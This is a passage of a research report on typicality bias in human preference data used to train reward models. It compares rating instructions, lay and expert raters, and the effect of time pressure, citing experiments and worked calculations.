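With a single overall score, raters decide how much each quality counts, and the collector cannot change those weights afterwards. Separate scores allow the collector to choose. If quality k has typicality weight αₖ and the collector gives it weight wₖ, the combined score has a typicality weight of

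α = w₁α₁ + w₂α₂ + …

Suppose typicality adds 0.1 points per nat to the correctness score and 0.8 to the clarity score. If the two scores count equally, typicality adds 0.45 points per nat to the combined score. Giving correctness a weight of 0.8 and clarity 0.2 lowers this to 0.24, even if raters score responses exactly as before.

This works only if raters can judge each quality separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly scored these lower overall more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although neither fault depends on the prompt. A bad overall impression apparently affected the specific judgments. If familiar phrasing creates a good impression, it could similarly raise every score, and changing the weights would then do little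 to reduce its effect.

#### Priming

The crowdworkers who checked each text against a list of errors also gave it an overall score. Their overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than scores from the group that hadn't seen the list. Hosking and colleagues concluded that checking for specific errors primes raters to take them into account. This suggests that asking about originality first might lead raters to value it more.

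But the two correlations are not quite comparable. In the primed group, the same people supplied both the error marks and the overall scores. Someone who wrongly thought a text contained an error would also score it lower, which raises the correlation even without priming. The average scores offer a little independent support for a priming effect. Falcon, one of the more error-prone models, scored 3.79 without the checklist and 3.66 with it, while MPT, which made fewer errors, barely changed, from 3.76 to 3.77. A cleaner test would compare both groups' overall scores with error marks from a third group.

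### Detailed criteria or a plain comparison

If naming qualities helps, a long list written by experts might help most. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such lists against plain comparisons on 30 legal tasks. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. Claude Opus 4.6 was prompted to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including precision and analytical depth.

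On some tasks, the lawyers scored each answer against a checklist, or rubric, that legal experts had written for that task and that listed points to award or deduct. On others, they chose the better of two answers and could not call a tie. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.150 | 0.908 |
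| Pairs in which the intended better answer won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The first row makes the difference look larger than it is for individual judgments. The correlation pools all the lawyers' judgments on a task and then ranks only three quality levels, so many slightly accurate judgments can produce a perfect ranking. The second row shows that individual comparisons were right about two-thirds of the time.

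Much of this success may have come from length. The intended better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the weaker answer in 300 pairs with a new version longer than the excellent one, and had some of the lawyers judge those pairs again. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Assuming the reversal changed only the effect of length, they attributed about 66% of the original advantage over chance to length. A longer answer may also contain more useful analysis, so some of this effect may not be bias. They reported no matching test for the rubrics, and the advantage of comparisons might shrink if length no longer indicated which answer was meant to be better.

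On about three-quarters of the rubrics' individual criteria, two answers from different quality levels received the same number of points. In five rubrics that the team examined closely, most items concerned completeness. Such a list may favour the standard answer regardless of the rater's taste, because an argument that the rubric's writers did not foresee earns no points.

The study cannot settle whether criteria help, because the lawyers who gave absolute scores had criteria and those who compared answers did not. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to inform comparisons rather than to assign scores. For creative work, that could mean giving raters a few qualities to consider before they choose. The answers and both kinds of judgment are public, so an analyst could calculate the answers' log-probabilities and estimate the typicality weight under each method, controlling for length.

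### Warning raters about typical responses

The most direct published warning comes from research on images. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) built pairs of images in which the more typical one got a detail of the prompt wrong. One prompt described a pond scene with an animal and a single small branch behind it. The correct image showed a cockroach and one branch, while the more typical one showed a cat but got the branch wrong.

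Six annotators judged 900 pairs of this kind. Their instructions were to consider only how well each image matched the prompt, and not to prefer an image for being common, realistic, attractive or prototypical unless the prompt required it. The majority chose the correct image in 91% of animal pairs, 86% of pairs showing people and 82% of object pairs.

All six annotators received the warning. Roy and colleagues report no uninstructed group, so the study cannot show that the warning helped. People may be good at counting branches whatever instructions they receive. The less typical image was also correct in every pair, so an annotator who read the warning and then always picked the stranger animal would have scored 100%.

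GPT-5 judged the images under a similar instruction and was right only 51% to 56% of the time. This doesn't show that it ignored the warning, because it scored each image separately on a four-point scale, and Roy and colleagues counted ties as failures. They also didn't report its results without the instruction.

The background-music experiment that Reber and colleagues describe is some evidence that warnings can work. But its participants were given another explanation for a feeling. Raters who are told not to favour the familiar have to notice and resist the preference themselves, which may be harder.

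A proper test would give one group the warning and another group the same instructions without it. The typical image should be correct in half the pairs. If the warning reduces bias, accuracy should rise when the unusual image is correct and stay the same when the typical one is. If accuracy falls when the typical image is correct, the warning has made people favor the unusual image even when it is wrong. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% would take about 610 judgments per group on the pairs where the unusual image is correct, before allowing for repeated judgments by the same people.

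### Separate originality scores and written reasons

No published experiment appears to have tested whether human raters who are asked to score originality separately differ from other raters in their overall preference for typical text. Evidence on the effect of written reasons is also missing, because Wang, Zeng and colleagues required every rater to justify each preference in 10 to 50 words and so had no comparison group.

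The rules for raters' written explanations could affect typicality bias in either direction. Raters had to avoid vague statements and first-person comments, which made it harder to justify a choice by saying that a response felt natural. But it is easier to point to a missing fact than to explain why a joke seems fresh, so raters who have to be specific may give more weight to faults and less to originality.

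Hosking and colleagues doubt that people's explanations of their judgments fully reveal their biases, and few raters are likely to write that they chose a joke because it was familiar. Written explanations still help researchers check whether raters understood the task. Researchers can also count how often raters mention originality or cliché, provided the analysis looks for those words. Wang, Zeng and colleagues grouped keywords under their five scored qualities, so their published counts don't show how often raters mentioned originality.

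### A sample instruction for judging jokes

Suppose a collector adapts ordinary guidelines to a set of jokes about coffee:

> **Before.** Read the two jokes and choose the better one. Consider correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness.

The revised version below draws on the evidence above, but nobody has tested it.

| After | Purpose of the change |
|---|---|
| Mark any joke that ignores the request or makes no sense. | Prevents broken text from gaining credit for being unusual |
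| Choose the joke you would rather tell friends who have heard the usual ones. You may mark a tie. | Replaces "helpfulness" with a situation in which staleness has a cost |
| Do not choose a joke because it is the kind you expected. Do not choose one because it is strange. | Warns against typicality bias and against overcorrecting for it |
| After choosing, score each joke from 1 to 5 for how funny it is and, separately, for how original it is. | Lets the collector set the weight of originality later |
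| Name the words or idea that decided your choice. | Shows whether raters followed the instructions |

Raters give scores after making their choice so that the originality question does not influence it. This protects only the first pair, because raters will expect the question from then on. To measure the effect of asking about originality, a collector therefore needs a separate group of raters who never see the question.

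Raters also need examples, preferably on a subject outside the collection so that the examples don't become templates. The old joke about the scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field could illustrate a low originality score. "The scarecrow filed its taxes as a lighthouse" could illustrate a sentence that is more original but contains no joke.

The line about friends reduces a bias but also changes what raters are judging, since a joke that many people know really is worse for an audience that has heard it. In the regression for comparing protocols, the leftover quality difference κ cancels only if both groups judge by the same standard. Here they would not, so the measured fall in α would combine less bias with a new definition of quality. A collector who wants to test the warning itself should add it alone in one arm of the pilot.

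### The risk of rewarding oddity

Instructions that mention originality may lead raters to reward nonsense. Nik Khah and Bahreini's model judge usually chose scrambled stories when asked for the more creative text. People would probably do so less often, but they might overrate a joke that is merely bizarre.

Scoring funniness and originality separately lets the collector limit this risk. Suppose the training score is F + wO, where F is funniness and O is originality. A familiar joke gets 4 for funniness and 1 for originality, while a bizarre one gets 1 and 5. The bizarre joke scores higher overall only if w is above 0.75. But if a fresh joke is as funny as the familiar one, it scores higher with any positive w. A small weight such as 0.1 therefore lets originality break ties that typicality may otherwise break.

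Unless the KL penalty is weak, overcorrection also has to go quite far before training favours improbable text for its own sake. For jokes of 20 tokens, a per-token α gives an exponent of γ = 1 + α/(20β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. If α is negative but γ stays above zero, the trained model spreads its output more evenly over equally good jokes but still favours the likelier ones. At zero, likelihood no longer matters, and below zero the model favours the less likely jokes. With β = 0.1, γ reaches zero when α is −2, meaning raters would choose the less predictable of two equally good jokes 77% of the time when their average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.6 nats. With β = 0.01, γ reaches zero when α is only −0.2, and raters would choose the less predictable joke just 53% of the time at the same gap. The objection is therefore much more serious when the KL penalty is weak.

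A typicality rate of 50% does not rule out the problem, since raters could favour stale jokes in some pairs and bizarre ones in others. The pilot should include pairs with one familiar, funny joke and one strange, unfunny joke. If raters choose the strange joke more often under the new instructions, the collector should revise the instructions before using the choices for training, even if the overall typicality rate has improved.

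## Choosing lay or expert raters

Expert raters, unlike lay raters, have professional training in the kind of work they judge. Training could plausibly weaken typicality bias, since someone who has read hundreds of short stories will recognise a stock ending. In the chord experiment that Reber and colleagues describe, novices preferred prototypical progressions and experts did not. But experts are scarce and expensive, and they may want different things from a chatbot than its users do.

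### Trained writers and lay readers on the same excerpts

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared lay and expert raters on literary prose. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of them graduates or students of Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in the United States. The writers produced excerpts of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, with the content of each excerpt fixed in advance. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same task and instructions, which included 20 sample passages by the author being imitated. This gave 150 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt. Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, which gave another 90 pairs.

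The same 28 writers judged the pairs, though never their own work, and so did 131 college-educated lay judges from the United States and Britain. Nobody told the judges which excerpts came from AI. Three experts or five lay judges compared each pair. The table gives the share of pairs in which the majority chose the human excerpt.

| Question and type of AI text | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|
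| Better writing, prompted AI | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Better writing, fine-tuned AI | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted AI | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 18.9% | 20.0% |

When judging writing quality, experts strongly preferred human writing to writing from prompted AI. After fine-tuning, they chose the AI writing in 62.2% of pairs, and lay judges chose it in 68.9%. Experts chose GPT-4o's writing in 12% of pairs before fine-tuning and 62% after, while lay judges' preference for it did not change significantly.

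The abstract's claim that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing is too strong for the prompted excerpts. The 44.0% result is 66 pairs out of 150, which chance alone could produce. A larger companion study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), found a clear but modest preference for prompted AI on writing quality among 516 lay readers. Its odds ratio, the AI excerpt's odds of winning divided by the human excerpt's, means that a lay reader chose the AI about 57% of the time.

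The same conversion implies that a single expert chooses the human excerpt about 73% of the time. The 82.7% figure is higher because majority voting exaggerates any preference the raters share, so 73% is the more relevant figure for a collector who plans to store individual verdicts.

The two studies also differ on whether a gap between experts and lay judges remains after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference, but they had only 90 majority verdicts per group. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who had far more judgments, found that experts chose the fine-tuned AI on quality about 58% of the time and lay readers about 70%.

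#### Agreement

Experts agreed with one another about writing quality much more than lay judges did. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report Cohen's kappas of 0.41 to 0.67 for experts and 0.07 to 0.22 for lay judges. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If both verdicts are equally common, two experts would agree on about 70% to 84% of pairs, and two lay judges on about 54% to 61%.

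Lay judges may have disagreed because they were careless or because they had steady tastes that differed from person to person. Asking the same people to judge the excerpts again could help show which, but nobody seems to have done this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which used a different task, the ten participants who repeated their judgments chose the same side 68% of the time. If lay readers of fiction are about as consistent, noise explains much of their disagreement and differences in taste explain some of the rest.

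#### Reasons

Every judge explained each choice in two to five sentences. Lay judges tended to reward writing that "flows well" or was "easier to follow", and they described emotional effects in general terms such as "moving". One lay judge asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long" in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences.

Experts wrote more than lay judges (an average of 126 words against 79) and quoted the text more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, imagery and rhythm, and marked down platitudes and over-explanation. For one pair of excerpts, an expert praised one for its "idiosyncratic narrative voice", while a lay judge preferred the other because the first had needed rereading.

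These explanations fit the processing-fluency account of typicality bias fairly well, since lay judges said they liked what they could read easily. But one trained writer also admitted, in an interview after the study, to having looked "primarily for just readability" and worried about having picked the easier excerpt over the newer one.

### Whether the difference is about typicality

The experiment compared human text with AI text rather than unusual text with typical text, and neither study reports the log-probability of the excerpts. Prompted AI prose is often full of clichés, so it was probably the more predictable text in most pairs, but it may also have been worse in ways unrelated to predictability.

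Suppose the excerpts were equally good and typicality alone decided the verdicts. With α at 0.57, as in HelpSteer, lay readers would choose the AI excerpt 57% of the time if its text were more predictable by about 0.5 nats per token. That gap is plausible, so ordinary typicality bias could explain the lay result. To choose the human excerpt 73% of the time at the same gap, experts would need an α of about −2, an extreme preference for improbable text. It seems more likely that experts also saw differences in quality.

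The companion study by Chakrabarty and colleagues comes closest to a direct measurement. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted AI texts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted texts, experts were much less likely to choose an excerpt with a high detection score, but lay readers were not. Stylistic features, mainly cliché density, accounted for 16.4% of the effect on experts. After fine-tuning, they accounted for 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. So experts penalised clichés, but most of their aversion to detectable AI text came from something else.

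The experts' taste may also be a convention. They had attended similar programmes, and several raised this problem in the interviews. One compared "the homogenizing voice of AI" with the homogenizing effect of American MFA programmes, and another noted that students arrive having read the same books. People from this group also wrote all the human excerpts, so an expert who preferred the human version was choosing prose by a colleague with similar training. Some of the agreement between experts may therefore reflect a shared idea of good prose, and a model trained on their judgments could replace chatbot clichés with those of writing workshops.

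The AI systems in the prompted condition also date from 2024, and newer models may write differently. That affects the size of the expert preference more than the reasons for it.

### Two kinds of reader

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for differences among 101 readers across five public datasets containing 1,471 stories. They described each story with 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, readability and variety of topics. For each reader, they trained a classifier to predict which of two stories that person had scored higher, and measured how much each feature helped the prediction. They then grouped the readers by these measurements, without using information about who was an expert.

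The readers fell into two clusters, one mostly lay and one mostly expert. Readers in the lay cluster gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while those in the expert cluster gave more weight to themes, rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional shifts. Literature students were split between the two.

One of the features was the log-likelihood of the story under a small Llama model, which is close to this report's measure of typicality, although the model was instruction-tuned. It had about the same importance for both clusters, but an importance score doesn't show whether readers preferred more or less predictable stories. The feature would be equally useful for predicting both groups' choices if lay readers always chose the more predictable story and experts always chose the less predictable one. Marco and colleagues inferred directions for some features from the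 stories each group favoured, but treated log-likelihood only as something both groups value.

The clusters may also partly reflect differences between the datasets. Each dataset had its own stories, scoring form and kind of reader, so we can't tell from these data how a critic and a lay reader would judge the same story. Lay readers preferred the AI 57.6% of the time in a dataset whose human authors were average writers, while experts preferred it 2.2% of the time in one whose human stories came from *The New Yorker*. The stronger human writing could explain much of that difference.

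The same datasets give a good reason not to equate "AI" with "typical". The *New Yorker* stories were at the less predictable end of the main dimension along which stories varied. But in the dataset judged by literature students, the human stories were towards the more predictable end, though there were only five.

### Who rates general assistant tasks

Most preference data concern everyday requests, for which "expert" usually means something looser than a trained writer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how raters were recruited for two of the datasets used in earlier sections. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference collection for reward models, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues give details of two more.

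| Dataset | Raters | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 189 people; two regular and two expert raters per pair | Through Prolific, a site for online studies, with education used to determine expertise |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 people; three to five per pair | Through Scale AI, from the United States only |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | More than 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions | Through Scale AI and, for the multilingual part, a translation company |
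| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Fewer than 20 trained annotators | Included some of the paper's authors |

The size of the pool affects how much any one person's taste counts. With fewer than 20 annotators, one person who likes bullet points or proverbs can noticeably affect the dataset, whereas among 6,400 people individual quirks mostly cancel out. Ferrara and colleagues counted 227 people in the MultiPref data they analysed, which puts that pool between these two sizes. A bias that everyone shares does not cancel out, however large the pool is.

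#### How often raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues called a pair divergent if raters disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which every rater chose a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divergent. Some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

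The gap between 39% and 24% is weak evidence of a difference between the two rater pools, because MultiPref's raters compared responses directly, while the HelpSteer2 preferences come from subtracting separate scores. The prompts and responses also differed.

The researchers then read samples of divergent pairs and classified the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting accounted for 20% and 32%, and what they called aesthetic taste, mostly in creative requests, for 14% and 22%. Mistakes in a response contributed in only 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement comes from differing preferences rather than error. The raters did not name the causes themselves, but the researchers' classifications make it hard to defend treating the minority verdict as a mistake.

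#### Experts and regular raters on the same pairs

MultiPref is valuable because regular and expert raters judged the same responses. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 of its response pairs to compare the two groups' preferences. For each pair, a language model marked which response showed more of a trait, such as verbosity. The researchers then measured how closely raters' choices followed the trait, on a scale where 0 means no relation, 1 means raters always chose the response with more of it, and −1 means they never did. They split each kind of rater into two sets and added GPT-4-Turbo's judgments.

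| Trait of the response | Experts | Regular raters | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts had the same preferences as regular raters, but weaker ones. The differences are small, and the raters, including GPT-4-Turbo, differed most on these five traits. If raters never called a tie, the verbosity figures would mean experts chose the longer response about 65% of the time and regular raters about 68%.

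Findeis and colleagues suggest that regular raters may rely on simpler rules of thumb. Another possible explanation is that experts called more ties or answered less consistently. Either would lower the measure roughly evenly across traits, and the experts' figures are between 84% and 94% of the regular raters' figures on all five. To rule this out, an analyst would check whether experts followed factual correctness at least as closely as regular raters did. If they did, their weaker attachment to length and formatting would be a real difference in taste.

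None of these traits is typicality, but MultiPref could be used to test whether the two groups differ in typicality bias, without new raters. An analyst would score the responses with a base model and estimate α separately for each group. Because both groups judged the same pairs, the leftover quality difference κ cancels. The dataset is also large enough. Detecting a fall in the typicality rate from 58% to 54% takes about 2,400 independent judgments per group. That rises to about 13,000 at 225 judgments per person with the modest clustering assumed earlier, and MultiPref has about 20,000 from each group before ties are removed.

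#### Length and order

An older study, Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023), found a larger difference between crowd workers and experts. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, language errors and factual errors. Then 377 crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons, and 20 experts made 200. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but no particular training in the subjects.

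Crowd workers and experts both favored longer answers, though experts did so less. Among crowd workers, a 100-word answer with several major factual errors scored higher than a correct 50-word answer, with an expected win rate of 58%. Among experts, the short correct answer scored higher, with an expected win rate of 69%. The expert figure is rough because it is based on only 200 comparisons spread over 12 kinds of answer.

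Wu and Aji's paper is inconsistent about the effect of answer order. The introduction describes crowd workers as almost unbiased, but the analysis reports that they noticeably preferred the first answer. Experts preferred the second and declared more ties. Wu and Aji showed each pair in both orders, which keeps these order preferences from affecting the totals. Crowd workers and experts agreed very little, with a kappa of 0.08.

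Wu and Aji left out creative writing because judgments of it are subjective, so their study is relevant to typicality only for what it shows about length. Longer responses tend to be more predictable per token, so raters who care less about length may produce a lower typicality rate even if they like familiar wording as much as other raters do. Any comparison of lay and expert raters should therefore control for length.

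Expertise gives no immunity, either. Length also swayed the experienced lawyers whom Yang and colleagues recruited.

### Whose taste should count

The case for expert raters is strongest in creative work. Experts notice clichés that lay readers miss, and they explain their judgments by pointing to particular words, which makes those judgments easier to check. They also agree with one another more than lay readers do, so it takes fewer judgments to establish which response the group prefers.

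But the group's preference may be narrow. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals, and found that one language model matched some experts' scores much more closely than others'. Giving the model an expert's own account of their criteria lowered its accuracy for seven of the nine. When experts rescored proposals three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, though the rest moved by a single point. The percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight repeated scores. High agreement among MFA writers may therefore reflect their common training more than expertise in general.

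The case for lay raters is that they resemble the people who will read the responses. Someone asking how to descale a kettle wants an answer that is easy to follow, so a rater who rewards ease is rating correctly. That preference belongs in r_true in the reward equation, but it will raise the estimate of α whenever easy text is also predictable. Replacing these raters with novelists to lower α could produce a model that users like less.

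Lay raters also vary in how closely they resemble users. The lay judges of literary excerpts all had a college education, and paid online workers are not a cross-section of the public. Raters' country matters too, so the Community Alignment researchers recruited in five countries.

Much of this dispute is about whether one reading fairly tests what users want. A lay rater reads the joke about the mugged coffee once, and it may well be the funnier joke that day. A regular user of the chatbot sees it, or jokes like it, again and again. The expert, who has already read the stock version many times, may better predict how that user will feel in a month. Zajonc's results suggest the opposite, since his subjects rated words more favourably after more exposures, but 25 repetitions of an invented word are a poor model of a year of similar jokes. No study in this area has followed the same readers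 long enough to find out.

For now, it seems sensible to choose raters according to the task. For instructions, explanations and most advice, lay raters' preference for clarity can be trusted provisionally, with experts checking the facts. For fiction and poetry, where users have often asked for something fresh, expert readers are worth paying for because they are less tolerant of cliché. Jokes fall somewhere in between, because anyone can judge whether a joke made them laugh.

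### Mixed pools and sending some tasks to experts

A collector can also use both groups, most simply by having two regular and two expert raters judge every pair, as MultiPref does. If the groups have different typicality weights, pooling their verdicts equally gives a weight close to the average. With an α of 0.57 for lay raters and, for illustration, 0.2 for experts, the pooled labels would have an α of about 0.39. The collector should record which group each verdict came from, since the two groups' weights can't be recovered from the pooled labels alone. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses MultiPref in a way that suits a mixed pool, training on the share of raters who preferred each response instead of the majority's choice.

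Having experts judge everything is expensive. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $7.50 per pair for judgments of writing quality, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. Part of the difference is due to the time each judgment took, since the literary excerpts were long and raters had to write down their reasons. Still, at $7.50 each, the 4,800 judgments in the pilot described earlier would cost $36,000.

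A project can save money by sending experts only the pairs on which their judgment is likely to matter. Choosing the pairs that lay raters dispute works badly for typicality bias, because a shared bias produces agreement. If every lay rater picks the familiar joke, the pair is not sent to an expert under this rule.

The typicality gap is a better guide, and a base model can compute it before anyone rates anything. Among equally good responses, the share of verdicts that the bias changes is roughly proportional to the gap. If the gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero, the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps accounts for about 44% of the changed verdicts. Suppose each of 10,000 pairs needs one judgment, which costs $1 from a lay rater and $7.50 from an expert. Using only lay raters would cost $10,000, and using only experts would cost $75,000. Sending experts just the widest fifth would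 cost $23,000 in total and address nearly half of the changed verdicts, if experts are less biased.

With this routing, the reward model would learn expert taste from pairs with wide gaps and lay taste from the others, and its scores might reflect the difference in standards as if it were a difference between the responses. To monitor that difference, the collector should have both groups judge the same random sample of perhaps a few hundred pairs, spread across narrow and wide gaps. This sample would be too small to measure a small difference in α but large enough to reveal a large difference in standards.

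Lay and expert raters can also split the work on each pair. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (2026) proposes an algorithm that splits an annotation task into parts, estimates how well each available crowd worker, domain expert or model does each part, and assigns the parts within a budget. For short stories, lay raters might rate whether a story makes sense and whether they enjoyed it, while experts rate only how clichéd its phrases and plot are. Whoever collects the data then decides how much weight to give the experts' ratings, and the lay raters' enjoyment stays in the data as a separate score.

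## Setting the time and workload of raters

A rater who is paid per pair, or who has already judged eighty pairs that afternoon, may skim both responses and choose the one that was easier to read. Even an expert who dislikes clichés may miss them when skimming. Deadlines, pay and session length could therefore affect typicality bias as well as accuracy. This is plausible, but the experimental evidence for it is weak, and some experiments found the opposite.

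### What the hypothesis requires

Haste or fatigue favours typical text only if four conditions hold. Raters must take in less of each response. They must miss mainly evidence about quality, such as a contradiction in the last paragraph, while still noticing how easily the text reads. They must then judge quality by that ease instead of the missing evidence. Text that reads easily must also be text to which a base model assigns high probability.

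The last condition is fairly safe to assume, since *Sounds easy, looks nice* lists a good fit in meaning as one of the things that make material easier to process. Some evidence also supports a shift towards easy material. *Increased Preference and Value of Consumer Products by Attentional Selection* cites research in which hurried consumers preferred information that took little effort and ignored more demanding information.

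Haste can distort preference data even if it doesn't make raters more biased toward typical text. Suppose one response is better by 1 log-odds but less typical by 1 nat per token. With α, the weight on typicality, at 0.57, unhurried raters choose it 61% of the time. If haste halves the weight they give to quality and leaves α unchanged, they choose it only 48% of the time. If haste halves both weights, they choose it 55% of the time. This general carelessness mostly adds noise, which more data can average out. Reducing only the weight on quality is worse, because the reward model then learns the wrong trade-off between quality and typicality.

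### What raters read before they choose

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read while they judged. They took 1,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's early helpfulness data and recruited 300 people, so that three people judged each pair. The text was blurry until the reader moved a mouse cursor over it, which let the researchers estimate how long each person spent on each word.

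People often chose a response before they finished reading. They rarely skipped words near the start of a response but skipped more and more towards the end. They also skipped more words in the response they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6), although the chosen responses were slightly longer. Their cursors paused on 55% of the words, but they may have read some of the others too, because readers pass quickly over words like "the".

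It can be sensible for raters to stop reading early when a response is plainly bad, but this is riskier with a story whose last line makes sense of an odd opening. People may also be poor judges of how much they need to see. In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018), people needed far fewer paintings to form an opinion than they expected.

In 54% of trials, readers went back to a section they had left. They reread the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, and the one they rejected in 25.4%. Among those who reread anything, 74% returned last to the response they chose, as if to confirm their choice. A rater who favours the familiar response early may therefore spend the remaining time looking for reasons to keep it.

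Annotators agreed 59% of the time. Rereading was more common among those who agreed, and switching between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. Annotators who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. There was no detectable difference in the share of words the two groups read (57% against 58%), so the study gives no sign that skimming reduced agreement. But agreement is a poor test here, because annotators who share a bias also agree.

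de Langis and colleagues did not measure typicality, but their public data would allow a good first test. An analyst could calculate the average log-probability of the words each person actually read, and of the words they skipped, and see which better predicts the choice. If only the words people read matter, stock openings have more influence than stock endings. The analysis would have to allow for the fact that readers skip predictable words more often.

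### Does time pressure strengthen liking for the familiar?

The clearest support comes from experiments in which people chose between tasks. In *Pressure and Perverse Flights to Familiarity*, Litt and colleagues found that people under time pressure more often chose a familiar task over an unfamiliar one, even though the familiar task was longer. *The Hidden Risks of Opting for the Familiar*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes another of their experiments. People first played a dull, difficult arithmetic game, then chose between a game with a similar logo and one with a different logo, knowing that the first offered fewer points. Those who needed a certain score for a chance at a $50 gift card were more likely to pick the familiar-looking game. The researchers suggest that familiar things seem safer under pressure. Safety probably matters less to raters, because they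 lose nothing by choosing an unfamiliar joke.

Gomilsek, Gaissmaier and Hoffmann (2025) ran a more controlled test in *The role of familiarity and recollection in value-based decisions*. Participants studied abstract line drawings, each worth between 5 and 50 points, and saw some more often than others. They then tried to pick the more valuable drawing in each pair. The researchers randomly assigned 57 people to a limit of two seconds per choice and 60 to no time limit. The time limit lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 56.4%. When two drawings had the same value, the limit did not make people choose the more familiar one more often overall.

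A deadline had a small effect on pairs of low-value drawings. People with unlimited time chose the more familiar drawing in 32.6% of these pairs, and people with a deadline chose it in 40.1% (d = 0.24, the difference in standard deviations). Both figures are below 50%, so hurried people still avoided familiar drawings that they remembered as poor, but less reliably. Random clicking would also move the figure towards 50%, although about the same share of people in each group seemed to be guessing.

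Experiments on liking itself have mixed results. Reber and colleagues describe a study in which easy-to-see circles lost their advantage when people had ten seconds to look. But when Forster and colleagues varied how long people saw drawings, the advantage of the clear ones did not differ significantly across the four durations (p = 0.94). All four were under half a second, so the result doesn't rule out a change over longer periods. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, 24 people who saw portraits for half a second strongly preferred the easier ones, but seeing the portraits repeatedly did not increase liking.

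Deeper processing may even strengthen a preference for the familiar. Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, notes that influential reviews found the most reliable exposure effects when people barely processed what they saw. But Kirby found that mental rehearsal increased liking, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that careful attention removes the effect.

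### Mental load and belief

Research on belief has larger samples, but it measures whether a statement seems true, not whether people like it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeating a statement made it seem truer by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was 0.42 in studies that gave people at most five seconds to judge, 0.27 in those that gave them longer, and 0.37 in those that let them set their own pace. These differences were not reliable, and few studies used fixed times.

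*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which 760 people judged news headlines, half of them with a six-second limit. The limit reduced accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%. People were much more likely to call a headline true if they said they had seen it before, but the limit weakened this tendency by about a ninth, a slight effect in the opposite direction from the hypothesis. Sultan and colleagues suggest that haste may interfere with the feeling of ease or leave too little time to recognise a headline.

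Distraction had a similar effect in *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect* (Ly, Bernstein and Newman, 2024). Participants read trivia claims and later judged a mix of old and new ones. Some also had to count the vowels in a word of each claim. The table shows how much repetition raised belief on a six-point scale in the second experiment (181 participants) and the third (162 participants).

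| When participants counted vowels | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| During first reading only | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| During judgment only | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Both times | 0.04 | 0.36 |

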